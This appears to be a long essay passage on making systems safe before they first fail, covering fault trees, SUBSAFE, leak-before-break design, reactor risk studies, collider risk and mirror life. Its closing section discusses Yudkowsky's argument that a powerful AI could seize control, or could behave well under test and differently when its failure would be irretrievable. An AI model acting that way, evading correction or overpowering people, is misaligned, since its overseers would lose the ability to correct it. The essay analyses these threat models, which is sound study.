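The US Missile Defense Agency used Leveson's version of hazard analysis on its real system in 2005, shortly before deployment. She says it finds more causes than older methods do, but she invented it, so she is not a neutral judge. Analysts using any method can miss a cause and have no sure way of knowing that they have.

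### A small fault tree

Fault trees are an older tool for tracing causes. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with an OR if any one would be enough and with an AND if all are needed together. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs with developing fault trees for the Air Force, to study Minuteman's launch control system. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints part of Bell's 1962 study.

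This is a simplified piece of the Minuteman tree, for an unintended electrical signal to one of the igniters in the missile's first stage:

- **A firing signal reaches the igniter** (AND)
  - The firing circuit sends current (AND)
    - *P*: the circuit's power is on
    - Something triggers the circuit (OR)
      - *S*: it triggers itself
      - *R*: it receives a signal from an earlier circuit
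  - The current has a path to the missile (OR)
    - *C*: a contact in the launch switch short-circuits
    - *D*: a fault drives the launch switch to its launch position
    - *T*: a test connection short-circuits

Writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition gives

signal = *P* × (*S* + *R*) × (*C* + *D* + *T*).

Multiplying this out gives six combinations of three events each, so none of the events listed could send the signal alone. Even if the signal were sent, the missile's first stage would not ignite unless something had also armed the igniter.

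Another branch of the tree, for a safety switch, consisted mostly of ORs because many single faults could arm the switch. The switch was part of a system the Air Force had added to protect against accidental launches. Its designers had made it arm itself when certain parts failed, so that an enemy could not stop the missiles from firing by damaging the switch. Engineers could see from the tree how much this choice had reduced protection against accidents, but not whether the reduction was worth it.

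A fault tree contains only the causes that analysts thought of. Boeing's plan assumed that people had connected and operated the system correctly, and its definition of a fault excluded human intervention. Analysts following those rules could easily have missed the problem with the Atlas silo's lift. Boeing says that engineers using fault trees removed many of Minuteman's hazards before they caused accidents, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest of its long-range missiles. Boeing had an interest in making these claims because it was one of Minuteman's main contractors. Many safety standards now require fault trees, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. Analysts can also use the trees to calculate probabilities, although the Bell engineers warned against relying too much on the results.

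### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.

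The submarine had about 3,000 such joints. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that this would not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints could have been defective, but the Navy let the submarine go to sea. The Navy could also have discovered the ice. According to a U.S. Navy history, ice formed in the air pipes of other submarines during later tests when crews fully emptied the ballast tanks.

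The US Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the USS Thresher sank. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents it as a model of accident prevention. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes its strict rules practical.

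The Navy certifies each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. Every piece of work on a critical part needs a record that someone else can check, such as a signed welding form or a test result. Without that record the work doesn't count, however well someone did it. The Navy does not use probability estimates as evidence, because people usually can't verify them. Managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety office audits both the managers and the authority. If anyone later disturbs a certified part, the people who restore it must document and sign for the work.

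Sullivan and NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the SUBSAFE programme, both report that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and has lost one since. That submarine, USS *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 with 99 men on board and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Leveson counts 15 losses in the earlier period.

The older average makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was, because it includes many early submarines and wartime accidents. Only three of the losses on Leveson's list happened between 1946 and 1963, or one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy could have expected about ten losses in the next sixty years, and the probability of one or none would have been about 1 in 2,000. Submarines and navigation also improved over this period, so SUBSAFE probably doesn't explain the whole drop in losses.

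The loss of *Scorpion* is weaker evidence for the programme than it first appears. Leveson emphasises that the Navy had put off the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections and safety changes to get it back to sea sooner. But she also thinks one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover weapons. Sullivan told Congress that the programme would not have prevented the loss. The 2005 collision of USS *San Francisco* is better evidence. The submarine hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor and tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the hull held and the crew managed to surface.

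SUBSAFE nearly decayed in the 1980s. Sullivan says that reviews found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat its standards as goals. Staff must now attend annual training, where they watch a film about *Thresher* and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Even SUBSAFE began with a disaster, which the Navy still uses to keep people careful. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was Thresher Ready for Sea?* concludes that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of the Thresher, but the Navy created the programme only afterwards, when it still had other submarines to protect. System safety also grew out of disasters, the missile explosions, and NASA adopted it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967.

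Engineers may have come closest to making a system safe before its first failure with nuclear weapons, since there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion to learn from. Leveson credits three simple principles. Engineers isolate the detonators from stray electricity, make the weapon respond only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and include parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. But American engineers developed the full scheme in the 1970s, after learning from partial failures. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, and in both crashes conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

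### Making a sudden failure gradual

Bell's engineers introduced fault trees with the example of a household water heater. If its controls fail and the heat stays on, pressure builds in the tank. A working relief valve lets the water out and floods the basement, which warns the owner. The tank bursts only if the valve has failed too. When designers can't prevent a failure, they can sometimes arrange for a smaller, more visible one to happen first.

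Engineers can design reinforced concrete beams to give warning before they collapse. Concrete withstands crushing well but cracks easily when stretched, so builders put steel bars in the side of a beam that will stretch under load. With a moderate amount of steel, an overloaded beam's bars stretch before the concrete on the other side crushes. The beam sags and cracks open, which gives people a chance to prop it up or leave. With too much steel, the beam may be stronger, but the concrete crushes first and the beam fails suddenly. A University of Michigan lecture tells students to use less steel than the amount at which the steel and concrete would fail together.

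The American concrete code requires a larger safety margin for members that would fail abruptly. According to Bentley's *Factored Moment Resistance*, a page from an engineering software manual, designers multiply a member's calculated strength by 0.9 if its steel would stretch enough before the member fails, and by 0.65 if it would not. To carry the same load, the more brittle member needs about 38% more calculated strength. The 0.65 factor matters mainly for columns, because the code now requires ordinary beams to be ductile (able to bend a long way before they break). Floor slabs can also break away around a supporting column with little warning, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Addressing Punching Failure*.

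Engineers try to design pressure vessels to leak before they burst. A crack in the wall may grow slowly for years, but once it reaches a critical length it tears through the metal almost instantly. The vessel gives a warning if the crack gets through the wall and starts to leak before it reaches that length. For a crack through a wide, flat plate, half the critical length is

*a* = (1/π) × (*K*/σ)²,

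where *K* is the metal's toughness, or resistance to cracking, and σ is the stress pulling the crack open. If a crack grows along the surface in both directions as fast as it grows inwards, half its length when it breaks through is about equal to the wall's thickness, *t*. The vessel should therefore leak first if *a* is greater than *t*.

Suppose a vessel has a wall 5 centimetres thick, a stress of 200 megapascals and a toughness of 150 (in megapascals times the square root of a metre). The critical crack size *a* is then about 18 centimetres, so a crack will leak long before it becomes critical. A stronger steel could hold the same pressure with a wall of only 2 centimetres, at a stress of 500 megapascals, but stronger steels are often less tough. If the toughness is 50, *a* falls to about 3 millimetres and the vessel will burst without leaking. Real calculations also have to allow for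 the shapes of the crack and the vessel, and some cracks grow much faster along the wall than through it.

A leak is useful as a warning only if someone notices it and understands what it means. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acidic cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The leak had left visible deposits for years.

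### Testing in stages and containing the damage

In staged testing, engineers increase the danger a little at a time and stop if something unexpected happens. The Navy tests a submarine's components first, then its systems, then the finished vessel. It reviews the evidence before sea trials and again before allowing unrestricted use.

Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. In 2006, doctors in London gave a new drug called TGN1412 to six healthy men, the first people to take it. The dose was one five-hundredth of what had seemed safe in monkeys. The men received it about ten minutes apart, so all six had taken it before anyone realised how ill the first was. All six had organ failure but survived. A longer wait after the first dose would probably have spared the other five. Regulators now generally expect researchers to give a new drug to one person and wait before treating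 the next.

Testing in stages also works only if the failure is survivable at the stage where it first appears. The submarine *Thresher* was on a test dive, going down in steps with a rescue ship on the surface, but the flooding became uncontrollable at a depth where nobody could reach the crew.

Containment is meant to make a failure survivable even if testing didn't reveal that it could happen. A reactor's fuel sits in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, and in most Western plants a strong, sealed building surrounds both. Much of the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the building kept nearly all the radioactive material in, and the industry could study what had gone wrong. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building, and its fallout spread across much of Europe. Engineers can rely on a barrier only if they know roughly what it will have to withstand.

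### Understanding the system and being able to say no

These methods require engineers to explain how the system works. They can calculate how a beam will bend because they have measured how steel and concrete behave, and Bell's engineers could draw a fault tree because they had Minuteman's circuit diagrams. Leveson argues that complex software already makes it impossible to anticipate everything a system might do. In 2019 she wrote that designers of nuclear command systems should not use AI at all, because nobody could give adequate assurance that it was safe. The fact that AI systems are far more capable now doesn't answer her objection, which was about whether engineers can justify trusting them.

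Engineers also need to know which losses they are trying to prevent. The Navy could keep SUBSAFE narrow because it knew what flooding does to a submarine. With a new technology, engineers may overlook the most important loss. Builders who thought carefully about fire but not about lung disease could reasonably conclude that asbestos made a school safer.

Finally, someone must have the power to refuse a design or delay its use. SUBSAFE's rules take priority even if managers complain that they will stop them from delivering a submarine. Cold War pressures led the Air Force to rush the Atlas F missile into service, and later led the Navy to cut short *Scorpion*'s overhaul. The Air Force abandoned the Atlas F when it found out what the repairs would cost, but it had a replacement on the way. Leveson wanted the Defense Department to give up technology it could not assure in its most important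 nuclear systems, but she doubted that it would.

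## How far can calculation replace experience?

Engineers can estimate how often a chemical tank will burst without ever bursting one. Suppose a tank has two relief valves, either of which can let out enough pressure to save it. In tests, each valve fails to open once in 1,000 demands. If the valves fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If the pressure rises dangerously twice a year, the tank should burst about once in 500,000 years.

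Probabilistic risk assessment applies the same reasoning to whole plants. Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of its component events, which are common enough to count. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which protections would then have to fail, often using fault trees, and add up the chances of all the routes they find. This saves a great deal of testing. By the rule of three, engineers who tested the valves as a pair would need three million demands without a double failure to support a figure of one in a million, while testing single valves takes only a few thousand.

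But the valves may not fail independently. One mechanic may have reassembled both of them wrongly, or the same sludge may have clogged them. Suppose 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables both valves. Shared causes then produce

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 50 double failures per million demands,

and independent failures add slightly less than one more. The tank should now burst about once in 10,000 years, or fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested. A third valve of the same kind would hardly help, because a cause that disables two identical valves will probably disable three.

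The 5% affects the result more than any other number in this calculation, and it is hard to measure. If engineers have seen 20 valve failures and none had a shared cause, the true proportion could still be as high as 14%. For shared causes to matter no more than independent failures, the proportion would have to be about 0.1%, and engineers would need to see some 3,000 failures without a shared cause to show that. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that would take three million demands, as many as they would need to test the pair directly. Engineers who want to claim a one-in-a-million chance of failure with less testing need some other reason to believe that the valves fail independently, such as having different makers and being maintained by different people.

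### The Reactor Safety Study

The first official estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster came from a poll. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, asked experts how likely such an accident was. The commission settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know "the exact magnitude of this low probability".

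In 1972 the commission began a proper calculation. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor (not the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen), directed it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. Their *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975 after three years and $3 million of work. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment of complete nuclear plants. The team analysed two American reactors, one of each main type, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They also estimated that most meltdowns would do the public little harm, because the containment would usually hold or fail slowly. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

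Critics attacked the study, and a congressman's misgivings led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, to set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to an NRC history, the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because there were too few data and partly because nobody could quantify shared-cause failures.

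The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings that January. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method but told its staff to use it mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which of two designs was safer or which accidents deserved attention first. It also warned them about trusting estimates "well below the values set by experience".

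EPRI, the nuclear industry's research institute, disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, much of the core at Three Mile Island melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large pipe breaks did, and the accident involved both. So although its estimate of total risk was unreliable, its ranking of accidents, which the critics had mostly praised, was a useful warning that the NRC could have acted on.

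### Comparing the estimate with the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to test the study's core-melt estimate. If the estimate had been right for all of them, about one core would have melted. Five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. This count leaves out several smaller, partial melts, mostly in early or experimental reactors. Five melts in 20,000 reactor-years is one per 4,000, or five times the estimated rate.

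This comparison isn't entirely fair to the study. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the two reactors the study analysed. The three melts at Fukushima weren't independent, because they all came from one tsunami, which flooded the backup generators after an earthquake had cut off outside power. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three accidents where the study's rate implies one, and chance alone would produce at least three about 8% of the time. The United States has had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, so the American record doesn't contradict that rate.

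Even so, Fukushima should count against the WASH-1400 estimate. Its reactors belonged to the same broad type as one of the two in the study, and a flood that disables all the generators together is a clear example of a shared cause. The NRC's list of technical problems to follow up after the Lewis review included earthquakes, fires and shared-cause failures. The Browns Ferry fire had happened seven months before the study came out. In the first precursor study, the rate of severe core damage for 1969–1979 was 46 times the WASH-1400 figure, which suggests that the estimate was too low for its own time, though the precursor calculation also had large uncertainties.

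The estimate was probably several times too low, which is fairly good for a first attempt at predicting something that had never happened in a large commercial plant. It was far better than the 1957 expert poll, if "one in a million" in that poll referred to anything like a melted core. But an error of this size would be a poor result if a single core melt could end civilisation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, and it still requires several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. Its usual benchmark is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Designers of newer reactors claim much lower rates, such as about one per two million reactor-years for Westinghouse's AP1000. By the rule of three, it would take six million reactor-years without core damage to support that figure from experience.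 In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Many of the designs now awaiting approval have never operated, so there is no operating record against which to check their calculated risk.

### Two calculations about bombs

Reactor engineers could at least count the failures of valves, pumps and generators. Physicists developing nuclear weapons had less evidence on the two occasions when they had to predict what would happen the first time something was tried.

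In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and making more nuclei fuse until the fire had spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report dated 1946. Such a fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei would fuse, so they made what they called "rather extravagant assumptions" in favour of fusion. Even then, the losses were always larger than the gains, by a factor of 1.6 at the closest point, about 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a far bigger bomb than any then planned, and the margin would be wider still if they had included another way the air loses energy.

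The physicists had done earlier versions of this calculation before the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, for the claim that they already knew ignition was impossible. The 1946 report is slightly more cautious. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect a spreading fire, but that further work is "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

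Calculation failed to predict the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce the tritium that feeds the explosion, and treated the heavier lithium-7 as nearly inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

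Los Alamos made both high-stakes predictions within about a decade. One important difference is what the physicists calculated. For the atmosphere, they looked for an upper limit and assumed the worst about what they didn't know, so a moderate error about nitrogen would not have changed the conclusion. For Castle Bravo, they made a best estimate by adding up the reactions they thought mattered, so leaving one out made the answer wrong. If they had calculated the largest possible yield, with every nucleus in the fuel reacting, lithium-7 would probably not have surprised them. An upper limit can also be wrong if physicists overlook a whole process, a possibility the 1946 report raises.

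### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are giving its chance if their argument is sound. The argument might not be. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

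Suppose the argument gives one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk if it does is also one in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000),

which is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

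For a common event with an estimated probability of 10%, the same correction would add only a tiny fraction of a percentage point if the argument were equally reliable. The correction matters when someone claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, and the disaster would be so bad that a one-in-a-million chance is worth worrying about.

One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation, such as the mix-up of metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, from mistakes in the model, such as leaving out lithium-7. The underlying theory can also be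 inadequate. Lord Kelvin used the best physics of his time to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

The formula's weak point is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people usually have very little idea what this risk is, and the one in 1,000 in their example is only an illustration. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. An error in an argument that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world would be no reason to worry about dropping one, because there is no plausible way for it to cause such a disaster. A figure like one in 1,000 is much harder to dismiss when physicists have proposed a specific mechanism for the catastrophe.

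### Particle colliders

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, are such a case. Physicists themselves suggested several ways this might go wrong. A collision might produce a clump of "strange matter" that converted all the matter it touched, or a tiny black hole that slowly consumed the Earth.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, physicists put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it didn't allow for the fact that people can only observe a past in which Earth survived. Nobody knew the flaw was harmless until 2005,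 when the collider had been running for five years and Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got an even lower estimate, less than one in a trillion per year.

A second argument can guard against a flaw in the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. As with the two valves, this calculation understates the risk if some flaws are shared, perhaps because both arguments rely on the same theory or the same people checked them. If 5% of flaws are shared, the chance that both arguments are flawed rises to about 50 in a million. A second argument is still well worth having, but it then reduces the risk from flaws about twentyfold instead of a thousandfold.

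Giddings and Mangano's 2008 review for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gave several arguments that black holes made there would not endanger the Earth. According to several theories, any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays (fast particles from space). If a black hole could be both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very dense stars. Astronomers still observe such stars.

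The evidence from stars is the most reassuring, because cosmic rays have already hit them many times at energies higher than the collider's. That makes the argument more like learning from experience than predicting a first event. It still involves some calculation, because particles from a cosmic-ray collision usually fly off at high speed, whereas a collider could produce slow ones that stay in the Earth. The physicists therefore turned to stars dense enough to stop even the fast particles.

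Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a small number is not very informative, because the chance that the estimate itself is wrong must be far greater. That seems right, since nobody has a record of 10⁴⁰ sound arguments, or even a thousand comparable ones. Ord and colleagues went further and said that the 2008 review should not have settled the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in its argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was.

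I expect the evidence from stars puts it well below that, and most physicists evidently agreed, so "nobody had shown" may be too strict.

### Mirror bacteria

Nature provides almost no evidence of this kind about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules together. We therefore can't infer from the long survival of ordinary life how it would cope with mirror life.

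Some scientists once wanted to build mirror cells, partly as factories for mirror molecules, which make long-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down. The US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million towards this in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But in December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

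Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, set out the reasoning step by step, beginning with food. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of it. A mirror version of the common gut bacterium *E. coli* could not use most natural sugars, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. It would probably grow slowly, but a slow-growing population can still spread if almost nothing kills it. The viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce in mirror *E. coli*, and the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it properly.

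Animals might be nearly as defenceless. Immune cells recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and must cut up bacterial proteins to organise a full response. Reversed molecules would probably interfere with both. People born with a genetic defect in just one of these abilities suffer severe infections, and 40% or more die despite aggressive treatment. An animal's defences resemble the independent safety systems of an industrial plant, and reversed molecules could be a shared cause that disables most of them at once.

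Some defences would still work, including the corrosive chemicals that immune cells use to kill what they swallow. Cooper and Sweere say it is hard to predict whether these could make up for the defences that fail. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the body can make antibodies against the coat of the anthrax bacterium, which contains right-handed amino acids, but they doubt that this would be enough. They also point out that mirror life might already exist unnoticed, since most microbes have never grown in a laboratory. There is no sign of it so far, but if biologists found some, it would be the same kind of evidence as the surviving stars, because the living world would evidently have coped with it.

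Other scientists think the warning goes further than the evidence. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 workshop disagreed about the threat and said that significant evidence was lacking, especially about whether mirror cells could survive in the wild. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where researchers presented possible benefits, including new drugs and materials such as mirror silk. Gérard Escher of the Swiss foundation GESDA worried about public narratives going beyond the science, and preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global rules (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

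These doubts weaken the argument for danger less than they would weaken a claim of safety. If a sceptic thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being right, and that there is no danger otherwise, releasing a mirror bacterium still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. For the risk to be one in a million, the sceptic would have to be 99.9999% sure that the argument was wrong. If the argument has five steps, each with a 60% chance of being right, multiplying them gives about 8%. The combined probability is probably higher, because most of the steps depend on the same premise, that ordinary life can't recognise or digest mirror molecules.

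Researchers can test much of this without making a mirror organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which should give a similar answer to growing mirror bacteria on ordinary nutrients. In one experiment, a strand of mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. Such tests can show whether each defence fails, but researchers would still have to calculate what happens when many fail together.

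Containment doesn't remove the problem, because even the most secure laboratories have accidents. Cooper and Sweere cite roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could undo that. A few existing antibiotics should still work on infected people, but nobody could treat forests and oceans. The risk is gradual until someone builds mirror bacteria, but it would be sudden after a release, because the bacteria could become impossible to remove long before anyone agreed on a response. WHO reports that the ability to build them is probably at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

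Most of the bodies that have taken a position want to use that time to prevent mirror life, though their recommendations are not binding. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can make such an organism. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had earlier devised criteria for risky experiments on viruses, concluded that mirror organisms fail those criteria while most mirror molecules pass. The National Academies workshop was not meant to reach a consensus and did not.

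Scientists who agree that nobody should make a mirror organism still disagree about where research should stop. Some would stop before building a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make mirror proteins. Others expect major obstacles between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell, and the ribosome would be useful for making drugs. Stopping before the ribosome would give up some of those benefits, but stopping only before the organism itself would leave much less time to notice that someone was about to make one.

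## Will there be only one try at aligning AI that could overpower humanity?

AI companies mostly develop their systems by trial and error. They train a system, see how it behaves, and retrain it to correct what they don't like. They take much the same approach to *AI alignment*, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. If a chatbot flatters its users too much, its developers can still retrain it, and users can see whether it has improved.

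Learning from accidents works while people stay in control of the system they are correcting. An AI system, or a group of them, that could overpower humanity if it tried has a *decisive strategic advantage*. The first time this happens is the *first critical try*. It is critical because people's safety then depends on the system choosing not to use its advantage. If it does use that advantage, nobody will be able to retrain it.

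### What Yudkowsky claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI published. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because an unaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone. His bar for getting it right was low, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

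He thought the problem could be solved. He expected that people with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He thought that if they had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) in six months.

He wrote that people could "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubted that the lessons would still apply to more powerful ones. Developers can't teach a system to be safe by letting it do something lethal and then penalising it. They have to train it where failure is harmless and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where failure could be lethal. Some problems may not appear until then, such as what a system would do with a real chance to replace its programmers.

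Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, produced them and found solutions that still worked on the real versions.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement describes an AI that people can safely test as "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier alignment techniques to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

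Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He complained that AI researchers kept misreading "only one try" as a claim that experiments are useless, and he suggested "irretrievability" as a name they might find harder to misread. In one of his comparisons, lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they would be honest with a billion, because a thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

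Small tests still have some value. Suppose that half of all candidates are honest, 40% steal whenever they can, and 10% steal only when the sum is large. Out of 100 candidates, the ten-dollar test catches 40 and leaves 50 honest people and ten patient thieves. Passing the test therefore raises the chance that a candidate is honest from 50% to 83%. Repeating it a thousand times would not raise that chance further, because honest people and patient thieves behave identically when the sum is small.

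### Two spacecraft and the Maginot Line

The 2026 essay is mostly historical cases. Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so they could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction.

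Yudkowsky concludes that having a way to make repairs doesn't remove the underlying danger, because the repair mechanism can break too. That is a fair warning about any plan to shut down or retrain an AI that misbehaves. But Viking 1 is an odd example of how hard it is to succeed the first time. NASA had never landed on Mars before, yet both Viking landers worked for years, when the plan was for about 90 days on the surface.

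NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that propellant leaked past some valves during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA understood the chemistry and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. The builders had adapted the design from Earth-orbiting satellites, where the parts had a good record, but those satellites usually fire their main engines soon after launch rather than after months in flight.

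The loss of Mars Observer is the best of Yudkowsky's cases for the claim that lessons may not carry over, but it also shows how people can recover from a survivable failure. In 1996 NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the lost instruments, and the spacecraft worked in orbit around Mars for nine years. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss was final only for the Mars Observer mission.

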